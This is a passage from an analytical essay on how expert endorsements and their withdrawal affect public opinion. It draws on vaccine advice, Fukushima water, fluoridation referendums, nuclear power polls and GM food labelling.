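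American states may eventually provide a good natural experiment. Many states, mostly led by Democrats, have stopped tying their policies to the CDC's, according to KFF (2026). Private insurers also pledged to cover all the vaccines at no cost through 2026 whatever the CDC advised, which rules out price as an explanation for most privately insured families. Researchers could compare uptake of the birth dose in states that kept the old advice and states that followed the CDC. But the two groups differ politically, and vaccination may already have been falling faster in one of them. Measles could also distort the comparison, since a nearby outbreak gives parents a reason to vaccinate whatever officials say.

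### The Fukushima water

Endorsements can also come from outside a country. Water used to cool the reactors wrecked at Fukushima in 2011 had filled more than a thousand tanks, and Japan planned to filter it, dilute it and release it into the Pacific. Filtering removes most radioactive substances but leaves tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. In a report published on 4 July 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, found that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement of that policy". Most news coverage treated the report as an approval, and Japan began the release on 24 August.

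Public opinion seems to have hardly moved after the International Atomic Energy Agency found in July 2023 that Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima plant met international safety standards. In an *Asahi Shimbun* poll in August, just over half of Japanese people favoured the release and about two fifths opposed it, much as earlier in the year. In a Kyodo News poll the same month, about 80% called the government's explanation insufficient. In late June, 78% of South Koreans told Gallup Korea that they worried about contamination of the sea and seafood, and roughly three quarters still did after the release began. China's government rejected the agency's finding and banned Japanese seafood on the day the release started.

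The polls have no control group, so opposition might have risen without the IAEA's report. In South Korea, the government accepted the report while the main opposition party dismissed it as tailored to Japan. The agency's founding statute also commits it to expanding the use of atomic energy, which gives suspicious people a reason to think it would approve a harmful plan. A finding about radiation also does not address a fisherman's fear that customers will stop buying, or a Korean's objection to Japan alone deciding what goes into a shared sea.

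### Does withdrawal move people more than approval?

By Bayes' rule, withdrawing an endorsement should change beliefs more than granting it did. Japan's HPV vaccination programme is the best test of this, because the same government withdrew and later restored the same advice. Uptake fell by roughly 70 percentage points after the withdrawal and had regained about 40 by 2024, even with reminders and free catch-up doses.

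The rule predicts incomplete recovery if people treat each verdict as separate evidence. The listener whose belief fell from 68% to 13% when the selective board reversed itself would return only to 32% after a second approval. A listener who just adopted the latest verdict would return to 68%. Habit is another possible explanation, because mothers and older sisters who skipped the vaccine cannot recommend it from experience.

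In the other cases, too, withdrawing support seems to have moved opinion more than endorsement did. Pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine cut the share of Italians and Spaniards who thought it safe by about 20 points, whereas full approval of Pfizer's vaccine and the IAEA's finding had small or undetectable effects. Surprise explains part of this difference. If people were already 95% sure that a regulator would approve a vaccine, and a refusal would have cut their belief in its safety by 40 points, approval should raise that belief by only about 2 points. The pauses came without warning and alongside frightening stories about individual patients. A fair comparison would need an unexpected approval or a withdrawal without a scare.

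The CDC's cuts to its vaccine recommendations came closest to a withdrawal of endorsement without a safety scare, since no new evidence of harm prompted them. Trust in the agency fell far more than belief that vaccines are "very safe". This fits the prediction's exception, which is that people who blame a reversal on politics should discount it. Democrats, who had the most reason to blame politics, turned most strongly against the agency. But in the experiment on the CDC's autism page, the new wording had affected both parties similarly.

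Judge Murphy's order restored the old schedule on 16 March 2026. The Harvard poll, which began three days later, found that only half of the public trusted the CDC's recommendations. The order had overruled the CDC, but the agency had not changed its position, so people had no new reason to trust it.

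## Public votes on water fluoridation

Fluoridation adds a small amount of fluoride to drinking water to make tooth enamel more resistant to decay. American systems that fluoridate aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre. A town's decision applies to every household on the public supply, whichever experts that household trusts. Many towns have decided by referendum, which provides a long record of how people vote after experts have advised them.

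American communities began fluoridating their water in 1945. Most major dental and medical associations, and most dentists and doctors, have strongly supported the practice since the 1950s (Martin 1989, *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*). The CDC ranked it among the ten great public health achievements of the twentieth century. Fluoridation now reaches about 467 million people, including 190 million Americans, according to *Water fluoridation today* (Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues 2026), a review by four British specialists who favour it.

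Fluoridation often loses public votes despite its expert backing. The magazine *High Country News* reports that it has lost nearly 60% of ballots since 1950. *When public action undermines public health* (Armfield, 2007) puts the share lost at just over 40% for American referendums between 1989 and 1994. Both figures probably exaggerate public resistance, because towns tend to hold a vote only where somebody objects. Where nobody does, a council can adopt fluoridation without a ballot.

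### How early support turned into defeat

Martin reviews how social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s explained the lost votes. The largest study, published by Crain, Katz and Rosenthal in 1969, compared how over 700 cities had handled fluoridation. Cities were most likely to fluoridate when party politicians ran the local government and citizens had little say. Nonpartisan governments, which made it easier for citizens to take part, were more likely to hold a referendum and therefore to reject fluoridation. The researchers concluded that "broad popular participation" led to defeat. They also found that the best-educated communities had the most trouble over fluoridation, which does not fit the idea that opponents simply lacked information. But a comparison of cities can't show why any particular person voted no.

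William Gamson and others blamed alienation for votes against fluoridation. They argued that people who feel powerless look for chances to strike at those they see as powerful, and that a plan backed by officials and dentists gives them one. Their evidence came from opponents' leaflets, interviews with campaign leaders and small attitude surveys, so it is more informative about activists than about ordinary voters. Their explanation also fits badly with the finding that educated, politically active towns rejected fluoridation most often. And alienation should have existed before the campaigns began, yet early polls often showed large majorities in favour in places that later voted no.

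Harvey Sapolsky tried to explain that swing with his confusion hypothesis, published in 1968. He argued that voters hear apparent experts on both sides during a campaign, and most can't tell how much more authority the American Dental Association (ADA) has than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition. They notice only that experts disagree, and they vote for what seems the safe course. This fits the combined effect of one board approving and another refusing, which should leave a voter who gives both sides equal weight more doubtful than at the start.

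Opponents don't need many experts to create this impression. When Hillsboro, Oregon, voted against fluoridation in 2024, Rick North, a former head of the American Cancer Society's Oregon chapter, was among the campaigners celebrating, according to OPB's *2 Oregon ballot measures tied to fluoride in drinking water fail* (2024). A voter could easily take him for a medical authority. Online searches also turned up mostly opposition. Armfield typed "water fluoridation dangers" into five search engines and classified the first 20 results from each; 97 of the 100 opposed fluoridation. Even the neutral phrase "water fluoridation" brought up 55 pages against and 29 in favour.

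Martin thought the hypothesis left a lot unexplained, such as why opponents managed to campaign in so many cities for decades while the similar campaign against pasteurised milk faded. It is also vague about what "safe" means to a voter whose water already contains fluoride. That voter might want to remove the chemical, leave things as they are, or simply vote "no" to whatever the ballot proposes.

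### Whether the experts really agreed

Martin's main objection was that nearly all these researchers assumed fluoridation was safe and effective, so they only tried to explain why the public was mistaken. Few of them cited the scientific literature, and they ignored or played down qualified dissenters. In 1960 a critic named Sutton examined the classic North American trials and found significant flaws in the methods of each, but no social scientist writing about the controversy cited his book. Exner and Waldbott, both physicians, had published detailed criticisms three years earlier. Voters who thought experts disagreed were therefore not necessarily confused.

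Later evidence partly supports Martin on the benefits. In 1989 supporters typically claimed that fluoridation cut children's tooth decay by half. The CDC now estimates 25%. A 2024 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical studies, concluded that starting fluoridation today may reduce decay slightly, and by less than in studies from before 1975. Rugg-Gunn and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to fluoride toothpaste, which became common in the 1970s. If they are right, the early trials may have been accurate, but campaigners who still cite their results overstate what a town would gain.

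The evidence on harm is harder to weigh. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program completed a review that linked "higher levels" of fluoride to lower IQ in children. KSL's *Utah is first state in the nation to prohibit fluoride* reports that a federal judge cited the review that September in a ruling that requires the Environmental Protection Agency to act. Much depends on how high those levels are. Taylor and colleagues pooled studies from several countries and found that IQ was lower where fluoride exposure was higher. For drinking water below 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the American target, they had limited data and were uncertain of the relationship.

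Five studies have compared children in places with and without fluoridation, according to Rugg-Gunn and colleagues. Two found no difference in IQ, and three found slightly higher scores in the fluoridated places. The Rugg-Gunn review advocates a position and contains at least one mistake. It states that the health secretary ordered counties in Utah and Florida to stop fluoridating, but state laws did so. The European Food Safety Authority found the evidence below 1.5 milligrams per liter inconsistent and insufficient to draw clear conclusions. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* describes research on more than 2,500 American children. Those whose mothers had more fluoride in their tap water during pregnancy scored lower on fluid cognition, roughly the ability to reason about new problems. Places with more fluoride in the water may differ in other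 ways, so this association doesn't prove harm.

Martin was right that scientists could reasonably question fluoridation, and researchers are still arguing about the American dose. But the dissenters of the 1950s mostly warned of other dangers, such as allergic reactions and cancer, and later findings on IQ don't show that they were right. Most of the evidence of harm concerns doses above those used in fluoridation, so it is more relevant to the EPA's legal limit for fluoride from any source, which is 4.0 milligrams per litre, nearly six times the fluoridation target. A voter who thought experts were evenly divided would still have been mistaken.

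### Portland, 2013

In September 2012 the city council of Portland, Oregon, voted 5–0 to fluoridate a water supply that served about 900,000 people. Voters had already rejected fluoridation in 1956, 1962 and 1980. Opponents collected enough signatures to force another referendum, which took place in May 2013.

The supporters' campaign, Healthy Kids, Healthy Portland, relied heavily on endorsements, listing the big medical organisations, every surgeon general and every president since Kennedy. All the city's newspapers also supported fluoridation. The campaign had about three times as much money as its opponents, more than $877,000 against $280,000 (Portland Mercury, 2013). Yet support fell steadily from over half, and fluoridation lost by 61% to 39%. On the bell-curve assumption, a fall from 50% to 39% is about 0.28 standard deviations. That is more than twice the average effect of a consensus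 message on personal belief, and in the opposite direction.

Opponents pointed out that the additive was an industrial by-product and that some samples of treated water contained traces of arsenic and lead, though at levels far below what the EPA considers unsafe. They also cited a National Academy of Sciences report of more than 500 pages on the dangers of high fluoride levels, although its authors had said explicitly that it was not about fluoridation. To voters, one of the country's most respected scientific bodies therefore appeared to contradict the dentists, much as Sapolsky's hypothesis describes.

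Factors other than confusion also hurt the measure. Supporters had held meetings with council members that did not appear on official calendars, and Kim Kaminski of the opposing campaign said that people who might otherwise have voted yes disliked the way the council had "rammed it through". Supporters based their case partly on helping poor and minority children, but the local branch of the NAACP, a leading Black civil rights organisation, opposed the measure. Weeks before the vote, a state survey found cavities in 52% of children aged six to nine, down from 64% in 2007, which weakened claims of a worsening crisis. Philip Wu, a paediatrician who spoke for fluoridation, thought that once opponents had raised doubts about the science, people felt free to bring in other values.

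High Country News also reported that Portlanders resented condescension from medical and dental organisations. If so, the long list of endorsers may itself have provoked opposition, though nobody tested this. The result shows that money, newspaper support and near-unanimous medical backing together were not enough to win the vote. It doesn't show that the endorsements were useless, because nobody knows how Portland would have voted without them.

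### Where the endorsers won

Ten years later, voters in Brigham City, Utah, kept fluoride by more than two to one, according to *Utah Moves to Ban Fluoride in Public Water*. ADA News' *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water* credits the dentists' campaign. Local dentists regularly attended council meetings and, in the months before the vote, urged colleagues to discuss it with patients at every visit. The ADA is one of the chief endorsers of fluoridation, so its newspaper had a motive to credit dentists. But fluoride's supporters had two other advantages, according to the same article. The city of 20,000 had fluoridated its water since 1965, and the proposal to stop came from officials trying to save money rather than from activists. Brigham City's voters probably heard much less from apparent experts opposed to fluoridation than Portland's did.

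The next table compares these two votes with five others. The figures come from OPB, the City of Hillsboro's *Community Advisory Vote on Fluoridation* (2024), KCUR's *Salina Votes To Keep Fluoride In Water* (2014), The Press Democrat, and ADA News' *ADA program helps voters reject anti-fluoridation measure*.

| Vote | Fluoride already in the water? | Share siding with fluoride | Effect of a "no" majority |
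|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, Oregon, 2013 | No | 39% | Keep it out |
| Hillsboro, Oregon, 2024 | No | 42% | Keep it out |
| Lebanon, Oregon, 2024 | Yes, since 2001 | 48% | Take it out |
| Salina, Kansas, 2014 | Yes | 67% | Keep it in |
| Healdsburg, California, 2016 (early count) | Yes, for over 60 years | 59% | Keep it in |
| Brigham City, Utah, 2023 | Yes, since 1965 | Over 66% | Keep it in |
| Rutland City, Vermont, 2024 | Yes | 60% | Keep it in |

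Voters kept fluoridation in four of the five votes held where it already existed and rejected it in both votes held where it did not. We would expect this if doubtful voters prefer to leave things as they are. But "no" won all seven votes, which we would also expect if doubtful voters reject whatever is on the ballot. The two explanations predict different results only in Lebanon, where a "no" meant ending a practice more than 20 years old. "No" won there with about 52% of the vote, too narrow a margin to settle which explanation is right.

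These seven cases are not a random sample, and endorsers' own publications are more likely to report wins than losses. Voters have also approved introducing fluoride, as in Utah's Salt Lake and Davis counties, which did so by citizen initiative about two decades before the state banned it. Still, if the pattern is general, much of what looks like voters' judgment of experts depends on whether the water was already fluoridated and how officials worded the question.

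The explanations for defeat in the American Dental Association's *Fluoridation Facts* (2025) also include confusing ballot language, because a "no" sometimes means support for fluoridation, and low turnout in special or off-year elections. Turnout doesn't explain these results well. Hillsboro rejected fluoridation by 16 points at the 2024 general election, with more than 38,000 ballots cast, while Brigham City kept its fluoride in an off-year special election.

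The city council of Calgary, Canada, ended water fluoridation in 2011. Within four years, decay in children's primary teeth had risen by 65%, according to *From Evidence to Engagement* (Torwane, Ha and colleagues, 2026). That figure overstates the effect of stopping, because decay also rose, though by less, in Edmonton, which kept fluoridating its water. About 62% of Calgary's voters chose to bring fluoride back in a 2021 plebiscite, and the city resumed fluoridation in 2025.

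Calgary is the clearest recent case of voters choosing to add fluoride. Unlike Portland's voters, Calgary's had evidence from their own children's teeth. Dental bodies had recommended fluoridation throughout, so their endorsement alone can't explain the change. The local evidence may have made the endorsement more believable, or it may have persuaded voters on its own.

### The objection to compulsory medication

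Many opponents would object even if every expert endorsed fluoridation. They argue that chlorine treats the water but fluoride treats the people who drink it, and that nobody should have to take a treatment they have not agreed to. This objection is a moral cost in the simple formula for acceptance. Winning a referendum does not fully remove it, because a majority can't consent for a neighbour.

Defenders reply that objectors can buy bottled water low in fluoride, and that people accept other public health limits on choice, such as seat-belt laws. Rugg-Gunn and colleagues call the concern valid but think the benefit to the community outweighs it, especially for children whose families can't easily afford a dentist. In a 1987 survey in north-east England, fluoridation was associated with 2.6 fewer decayed, missing or filled teeth per child in the poorest group and 1.1 fewer in the richest.

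The dispute is about who should have the expense and trouble of getting what they want. Objectors in a fluoridated town must buy other water. In other towns, families who want the protection must buy fluoride toothpaste or tablets and remember to use them, and the children of those who don't will have more decay. Some countries add fluoride to table salt instead and let shoppers choose. The objectors' case is stronger now than in the 1950s because fluoride toothpaste has reduced the benefit of fluoridating the water.

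Committed opponents usually combine the moral objection with doubts about safety. Torwane and colleagues interviewed 14 people recruited through a Facebook group of more than 85,000 opponents. Thirteen said that fluoridation poses health risks, and ten saw no significant benefit. Six would accept it only with consent, and four would not accept it under any condition. The sample is small and drawn from activists, so it does not show what voters think. Most voters in places like Salina and Brigham City evidently did not find the moral objection decisive, or no longer thought of their tap water as medicine.

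### Bans and council votes since 2025

Politicians have recently adopted the argument about consent. In March 2025 Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation. The bill's sponsor, Stephanie Gricius, accepted that fluoride has benefits but called it a matter of "individual choice", according to Fortune (2025). Florida followed in May, and Governor Ron DeSantis described fluoridation as "basically forced medication" (WLRN's *Gov. Ron DeSantis signs measure banning fluoride in Florida tap water* (2025)).

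The Utah law leaves the choice about fluoride to individuals, so communities can no longer vote on it, according to *Utah Becomes First State to Ban Fluoridation in Drinking Water* (2025) by ASDWA, the association of state drinking water officials. The law overrode the voters of Brigham City, who had chosen to keep fluoride less than two years earlier. Todd Weiler, a Republican state senator who voted against the bill, was uneasy about the legislature telling cities what to do, Ballotpedia (2025) reports. However, in KSL's *Poll*, taken afterwards, 47% of Utah voters supported the ban and 37% opposed it.

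The old finding that public participation defeats fluoridation now needs qualifying. Elected officials once protected fluoridation from public opposition in many cities, but legislators imposed both statewide bans. Voters in Oregon and Washington rejected proposed statewide bans in 1976, by 57% to 43% and 65% to 35%. In DeForest, Wisconsin, voters recalled a village trustee in September 2025 after an anti-fluoride vote (WPR, 2025).

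Other decisions have gone both ways:

- In Tennessee, a bill to ban fluoridation failed in committee by 5–4, after a similar one had failed 6–3 a year earlier, as Azimipour, a dental hygienist who counted the votes, recalls.
- Connecticut wrote the 0.7-milligram level into state law so that federal changes would not alter it (ADA News' *Connecticut bill defends community water fluoridation*).
- The council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 in September 2026 to stop. Members in the majority said the city should not force fluoride on residents, according to Charniak (2026), in *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*.
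- A water district in High Ridge, Missouri, will stop in January 2027 (Stetina, in *High Ridge water district to cease fluoridation*).

Federal advice is also in doubt. In April 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said he would tell the CDC to stop recommending fluoridation. Rugg-Gunn and colleagues write that the CDC received such an order that year, but in August 2026 the EPA (2026) still gave 0.7 milligrams per litre as the CDC's recommended level. The EPA is reviewing the toxicity of fluoride, including its effects on children's IQ, years ahead of schedule. It has published a protocol but no conclusions, and the draft assessment must still go through public comment and outside peer review. Whatever the review finds, campaigners will be able to quote a federal agency, and if it finds a risk at 0.7 milligrams per litre, voters will find it much harder to tell the two sides' experts apart.

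### Polls and message tests

In an April 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,639 American adults, 43% favoured fluoride in public drinking water, 26% opposed it and 30% neither favoured nor opposed it. 46% were not familiar with the use of fluoride in water supplies, and 41% didn't know whether their own community's water contained it.

Fluoridation could still lose despite its 17-point lead, as early polls also looked comfortable in the towns that Sapolsky studied. If everyone without a preference voted no, it would lose by about 57% to 43% without any supporter changing sides. That is close to the result in Hillsboro, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because some undecided people would vote yes and others would stay at home.

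The survey also suggests that trust in an endorser may have little effect on support for what it endorses. While 74% of adults were confident that the ADA gives trustworthy information about fluoride, 34% were confident in Kennedy. At least 31% of adults trusted the ADA but didn't favour fluoridation, a minimum that assumes everyone who favoured it trusted the ADA. The pattern was clearer among supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement, 68% of whom had confidence in the ADA, but who opposed fluoridating their own community's water by 41% to 26%. Since 74% of them trusted Kennedy, many trusted two sources that contradict each other.

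Some people may trust the ADA without knowing what it recommends. Telling them its position would be a fair test of whether endorsement changes opinion, but the available tests come from advocates. *Public Opinion on Water Fluoridation* reports research that CareQuest Institute, which supports fluoridation, carried out with a marketing firm in July 2025. It found that 52% of Americans supported fluoridation and 19% opposed it, a wider lead than in the Annenberg survey. One of the strongest messages was that every major US health organisation supports fluoridation, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Mayo Clinic. Other strong messages cited the number of studies, the reduction in tooth decay and Calgary's experience.

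CareQuest says that such statements increased support, but it gives no effect sizes and doesn't describe a control group. So we can't tell how much the endorsement added, or whether it worked better than the plain claim about decay. The research also found that 14% of Americans would actively defend fluoridation and 15% would actively work to remove it, so the most committed people on each side are about equal in number despite the wide gap in general support. Tim Hibbitts, a veteran Portland pollster, estimated that greater passion can easily be worth 5 to 10 points in a vote.

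Unlike a campaign, polls in Britain give people only the supporters' case. Rugg-Gunn and colleagues report that between two thirds and three quarters of respondents support adding fluoride to water if it can help reduce tooth decay. The question mentions the benefit but not the possible harm or the objection about consent. A more realistic test would randomly assign people to read an expert endorsement or not, show everyone the opponents' leaflet, and then ask them to vote.

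## Long-run opinion on nuclear power and genetically modified food

Expert bodies have endorsed nuclear power since the 1950s and GM food since the 1990s, long enough for even a slow effect on opinion to show, whereas a fluoridation campaign lasts a few months. A constant endorsement can't explain why support rises in one decade and falls in the next, though it may keep support higher than it would otherwise be. The most informative periods are therefore those when expert statements changed, or when opinion changed even though the statements had not.

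### Three Mile Island and the turn against nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* follows the Harris poll's question about building more plants. Supporters' lead over opponents fell from 26 points before the accident to one point just after it, then recovered to 19 by August. In late October the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter had appointed to investigate, published a report that sharply criticised the industry and its regulator. Opponents outnumbered supporters twice in the following weeks, but by January 1980 supporters led again, by 12 points.

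The lead thus fell by more than 19 points when the experts' critical report came out, nearly as much as the 25 points lost after the accident itself. The fall was temporary, and some of it may have been due to news coverage, since the report put the accident back on front pages.

The longer decline had started earlier. In October 1978 Harris had already found Americans opposed to a nuclear plant in their own community by 56% to 35%. Experts still supported nuclear power. Cohen and Lichter's *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* reports an October 1980 survey in which 95% of outside experts supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. A separate survey of 279 energy scientists gave almost identical figures. Yet most Americans opposed nuclear power in the 1980s.

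This is weaker evidence against an effect of endorsement than it looks, because the public may not have known how much experts agreed. Cohen and Lichter found more support among scientists than many people expected. Their outside experts also included scientists at national laboratories and consultants to nuclear service firms, whose views a suspicious listener would discount.

It is unclear when most Americans turned against nuclear power. According to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 62% opposed building more plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the first time a majority had done so. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Rosa also says Chernobyl turned ambivalence into lasting opposition. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa dates the shift to the early 1980s, links it to the build-up of nuclear weapons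 in Europe and says Chernobyl had little effect. Neither account attributes the shift to a change in reactor experts' views.

### Accidents abroad

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe*, compared countries using polls from 1977 to 2016. They scored each country's opinion as

$$\text{acceptance} = \frac{\%\text{ in favour}}{\%\text{ in favour} + \%\text{ opposed}}$$

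so that 0.5 means an even split, ignoring people with no opinion. The median falls from the year before each accident to the year after were:

| Accident | Countries with data | Median fall in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 11 | 0.109 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 17 | 0.333 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 32 | 0.165 |

An immediate fall in support as large as the one after Chernobyl would have turned a country that favoured nuclear power by 55 to 45 into one that opposed it by 78 to 22. Across 23 countries, support fell by an average of only about 0.1 between the years before Fukushima and the years after.

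Countries reacted very differently to the same accident. After Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power rose in France and Sweden. It rose in France even though 97% of French people had heard of the accident and only 13% agreed that France was immune from one like it, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Bauer and colleagues explain such differences by cultural memory, the stock of images and past reactions through which a country interprets a new accident. Countries that had reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima (a correlation of 0.84), but only 11 countries had data for both. A country's distance from Fukushima had no reliable effect on its reaction.

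Surveys taken only after an accident are a poor guide to its effect, because people overestimate how far they have changed their minds. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), researchers in Switzerland, avoided this problem in *Acceptance of nuclear power* by surveying the same 463 people in autumn 2010, before the Fukushima accident, then just after it and again six months later. They found that the accident had lowered acceptance.

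Germany also consulted an ethics commission after the Fukushima accident. In May 2011 the government's Reactor Safety Commission found German plants better protected than Fukushima against power failure and flooding. Two weeks later the ethics commission, appointed by Chancellor Angela Merkel, recommended closing them all within a decade. Parliament then set a final closing date of the end of 2022, and the last three reactors shut in April 2023. Most Germans already wanted to phase out nuclear power, so the ethics commission probably endorsed public opinion more than it shaped it. Public opinion later shifted despite the commission's recommendation. In August 2022, with gas prices soaring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, an ARD poll found that only 15% of Germans wanted the last plants to close at the end of that year as planned.

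### Energy prices and party positions

Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear energy to provide electricity:

| Year | In favour | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | Eight years after Chernobyl |
| 2010 | 62% | The year before Fukushima |
| 2012 | 57% | The year after Fukushima |
| 2016 | 44% | Cheap petrol |
| 2019 | 49% | |
| 2022 | 51% | Russia had just invaded Ukraine |
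| 2023 | 55% | |
| 2025 | 61% | Technology companies seeking power for data centres |

Support for nuclear power fell more between 2012 and 2016, when there was no major accident, than around Fukushima. Gallup suggests that low petrol prices in 2016 reduced people's interest in other energy sources, and that inflation since 2021 may have had the opposite effect. The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy peaked at 47% in 2022, when support for nuclear power was 51%. Worry then fell to 35% while support rose to 61%. If prices caused the rise, they did so with a delay, or by leading politicians and companies to argue for nuclear power.

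The European evidence gives more support to the view that energy prices affect opinion. In Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, support for nuclear power rose from 37% in 2005 to 44% in 2008, while oil prices climbed and governments presented nuclear power as a way to limit climate change.

Years of approvals by Japan's new nuclear regulator did not produce majority support for restarting reactors. The regulator was created in 2012 and began approving restarts under stricter rules in 2014, but for years afterwards opponents still clearly outnumbered supporters in *Asahi Shimbun* polls. In February 2022 the newspaper found 38% in favour of restarts and 47% against. A year later, after a sharp rise in energy bills, 51% were in favour and 42% against, the first majority for restarts since the Fukushima accident. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had also announced a return to nuclear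 power in August 2022, so the gain can't be credited to prices alone.

In the US, party leaders could have caused some of the recent rise in support. The 2020 Democratic platform supported nuclear power for the first time since 1972. Between 2020 and 2025, support for more plants rose by 15 points among Democrats, but by 16 among Republicans, whose leaders had favoured nuclear power all along. Donald Trump signed four executive orders to expand nuclear capacity in May 2025, after the fieldwork for that year's Gallup and Pew polls, so the orders can't explain the rise up to then. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Democrats who want the government to encourage nuclear production grew between 2022 and 2023 but has not grown since.

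Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found a 10-point gap between the parties on whether to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the smallest for any of six energy sources. Opposition to a plant in one's own area had fallen from 63% in 2001 to 53%. Men and women differed more than the parties did, with 67% of women and 38% of men opposing a local plant.

People who support nuclear power seldom give expert assurances of safety as their reason. When Pew Research Center asked supporters to explain their view in their own words, 40% mentioned clean or low-carbon energy and 13% mentioned safety. Among opponents, 44% mentioned danger. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, likewise finds that perceived benefits predict support better than perceived risks do. It adds that most Americans think about nuclear power only when a pollster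 asks. If so, many expert endorsements will have gone unnoticed.

Sponsors and question wording also affect the figures. Bisconti's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) found 72% in favour with a question almost identical to Gallup's. Bisconti's results include no one without an opinion, but excluding such people from Gallup's figures raises its 61% only to 64%. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (November 2026) reported that 81% thought it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar. The question mentioned affordable electricity but not accidents or waste.

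After Three Mile Island, pollsters could shift opposition to new nuclear plants by 40 points by varying how much assurance of safety the question gave. Between 67% and 75% approved of a halt to new plants until the safety questions were answered, while only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government required better standards. People in these polls were willing to accept a plant that really was safer, but an actual endorsement has to convince them that it is.

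### GM food before and after 2016

GM food received two prominent endorsements in 2016. On 17 May a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported finding no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market posed greater risks to human health than conventional ones. At the end of June more than 100 Nobel laureates published a letter urging Greenpeace to stop campaigning against GM crops, especially Golden Rice, which was modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency.

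Pew polls show no sign that either document reassured the public. The share of Americans who thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods rose from 39% in May and June 2016 to 49% in spring 2018 and 51% in autumn 2019. Concern might have risen more without the endorsements, but this can't be tested because no comparable population went without them. If the endorsements did reassure people, other influences outweighed that effect.

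The report was unlikely to change public opinion much. Scientific bodies had already declared GM food safe many times, and by Bayes' rule an expected verdict moves belief very little. Most people probably never heard about the report. Those who read it closely would have found a lukewarm account of the benefits, because the committee saw no sign in national data that GM crops had made American yields grow faster. If perceived benefit matters more than perceived risk, a report that found the food safe but the gains modest was a weak argument for GM food. An experiment run after the report, described earlier, also found no evidence that consensus messages about GM organisms change minds.

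Europe's longer record also gives little sign that expert endorsement increases public acceptance of GM food. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In that year's Eurobarometer survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

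### Vermont's label

On 1 July 2016, Vermont became the only American state to require labels on GM food. The required wording, such as "produced with genetic engineering", gave no assurance of safety. Many in the food industry had feared that shoppers would read the labels as a warning.

In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare opposition to GM food in Vermont and the rest of the country, before and after mandatory labels appeared in Vermont. They estimated that the labels reduced opposition by 19%, a relative fall that would take opposition from 50% to about 40%.

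The study has two main weaknesses. The figures for Vermont came from a state poll and the national ones from a separate online survey with different questions. This doesn't bias the estimate if the two would have moved in parallel without the labels, but nobody can check this for the period after the labels appeared. The law was also short-lived, because Congress replaced it with a national standard at the end of July. Several large manufacturers had already put the labels on products sold nationwide, so shoppers elsewhere saw some of them too, which would make the estimate too low.

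Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels give consumers a sense of control. A label may also reassure people because a company that discloses an ingredient seems to have nothing to hide. Similarly, in an earlier survey of 396 people in Britain, *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found that people considered four measures particularly important for maintaining trust in the regulation of GM crops: labelling, public consultation, company liability for damage, and a test to detect GM produce, none of which is a statement that the food is safe.

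Vermont's experience can't establish that disclosure works better than reassurance, because nobody tried both on the same population. The state legislature passed the labeling law in 2014 after a long public campaign, and some of the fall in opposition may reflect satisfaction at having won. If so, a label imposed by a distant government would reduce opposition less.

### Whether trust causes acceptance

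People who trust the regulators of a technology are more likely to accept it, so regulators often conclude that they should build trust to gain acceptance. This fits the causal chain account, in which trust makes a technology seem safer and more useful, and these perceptions lead to acceptance. In the rival associationist account, people first have a general feeling about the technology, good or bad, and it shapes their other judgments, including their opinion of the regulator. A shopper who is happy to eat GM food, for example, would therefore have no objection to the agency that allowed it.

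The two accounts predict different correlations. Suppose every direct link has a strength of 0.6. If acceptance shapes both trust and perceived safety, the correlation between trust and perceived safety is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Holding acceptance constant gives

$$r_{TS\cdot A} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TA}\,r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TA}^2)(1-r_{SA}^2)}} = \frac{0.36 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{0.64} = 0$$

where *T* is trust, *S* perceived safety and *A* acceptance. In other words, among people who accept GM food equally, those who trust the regulator more don't think the food any safer. If trust instead works through perceived safety, the same calculation gives about 0.51.

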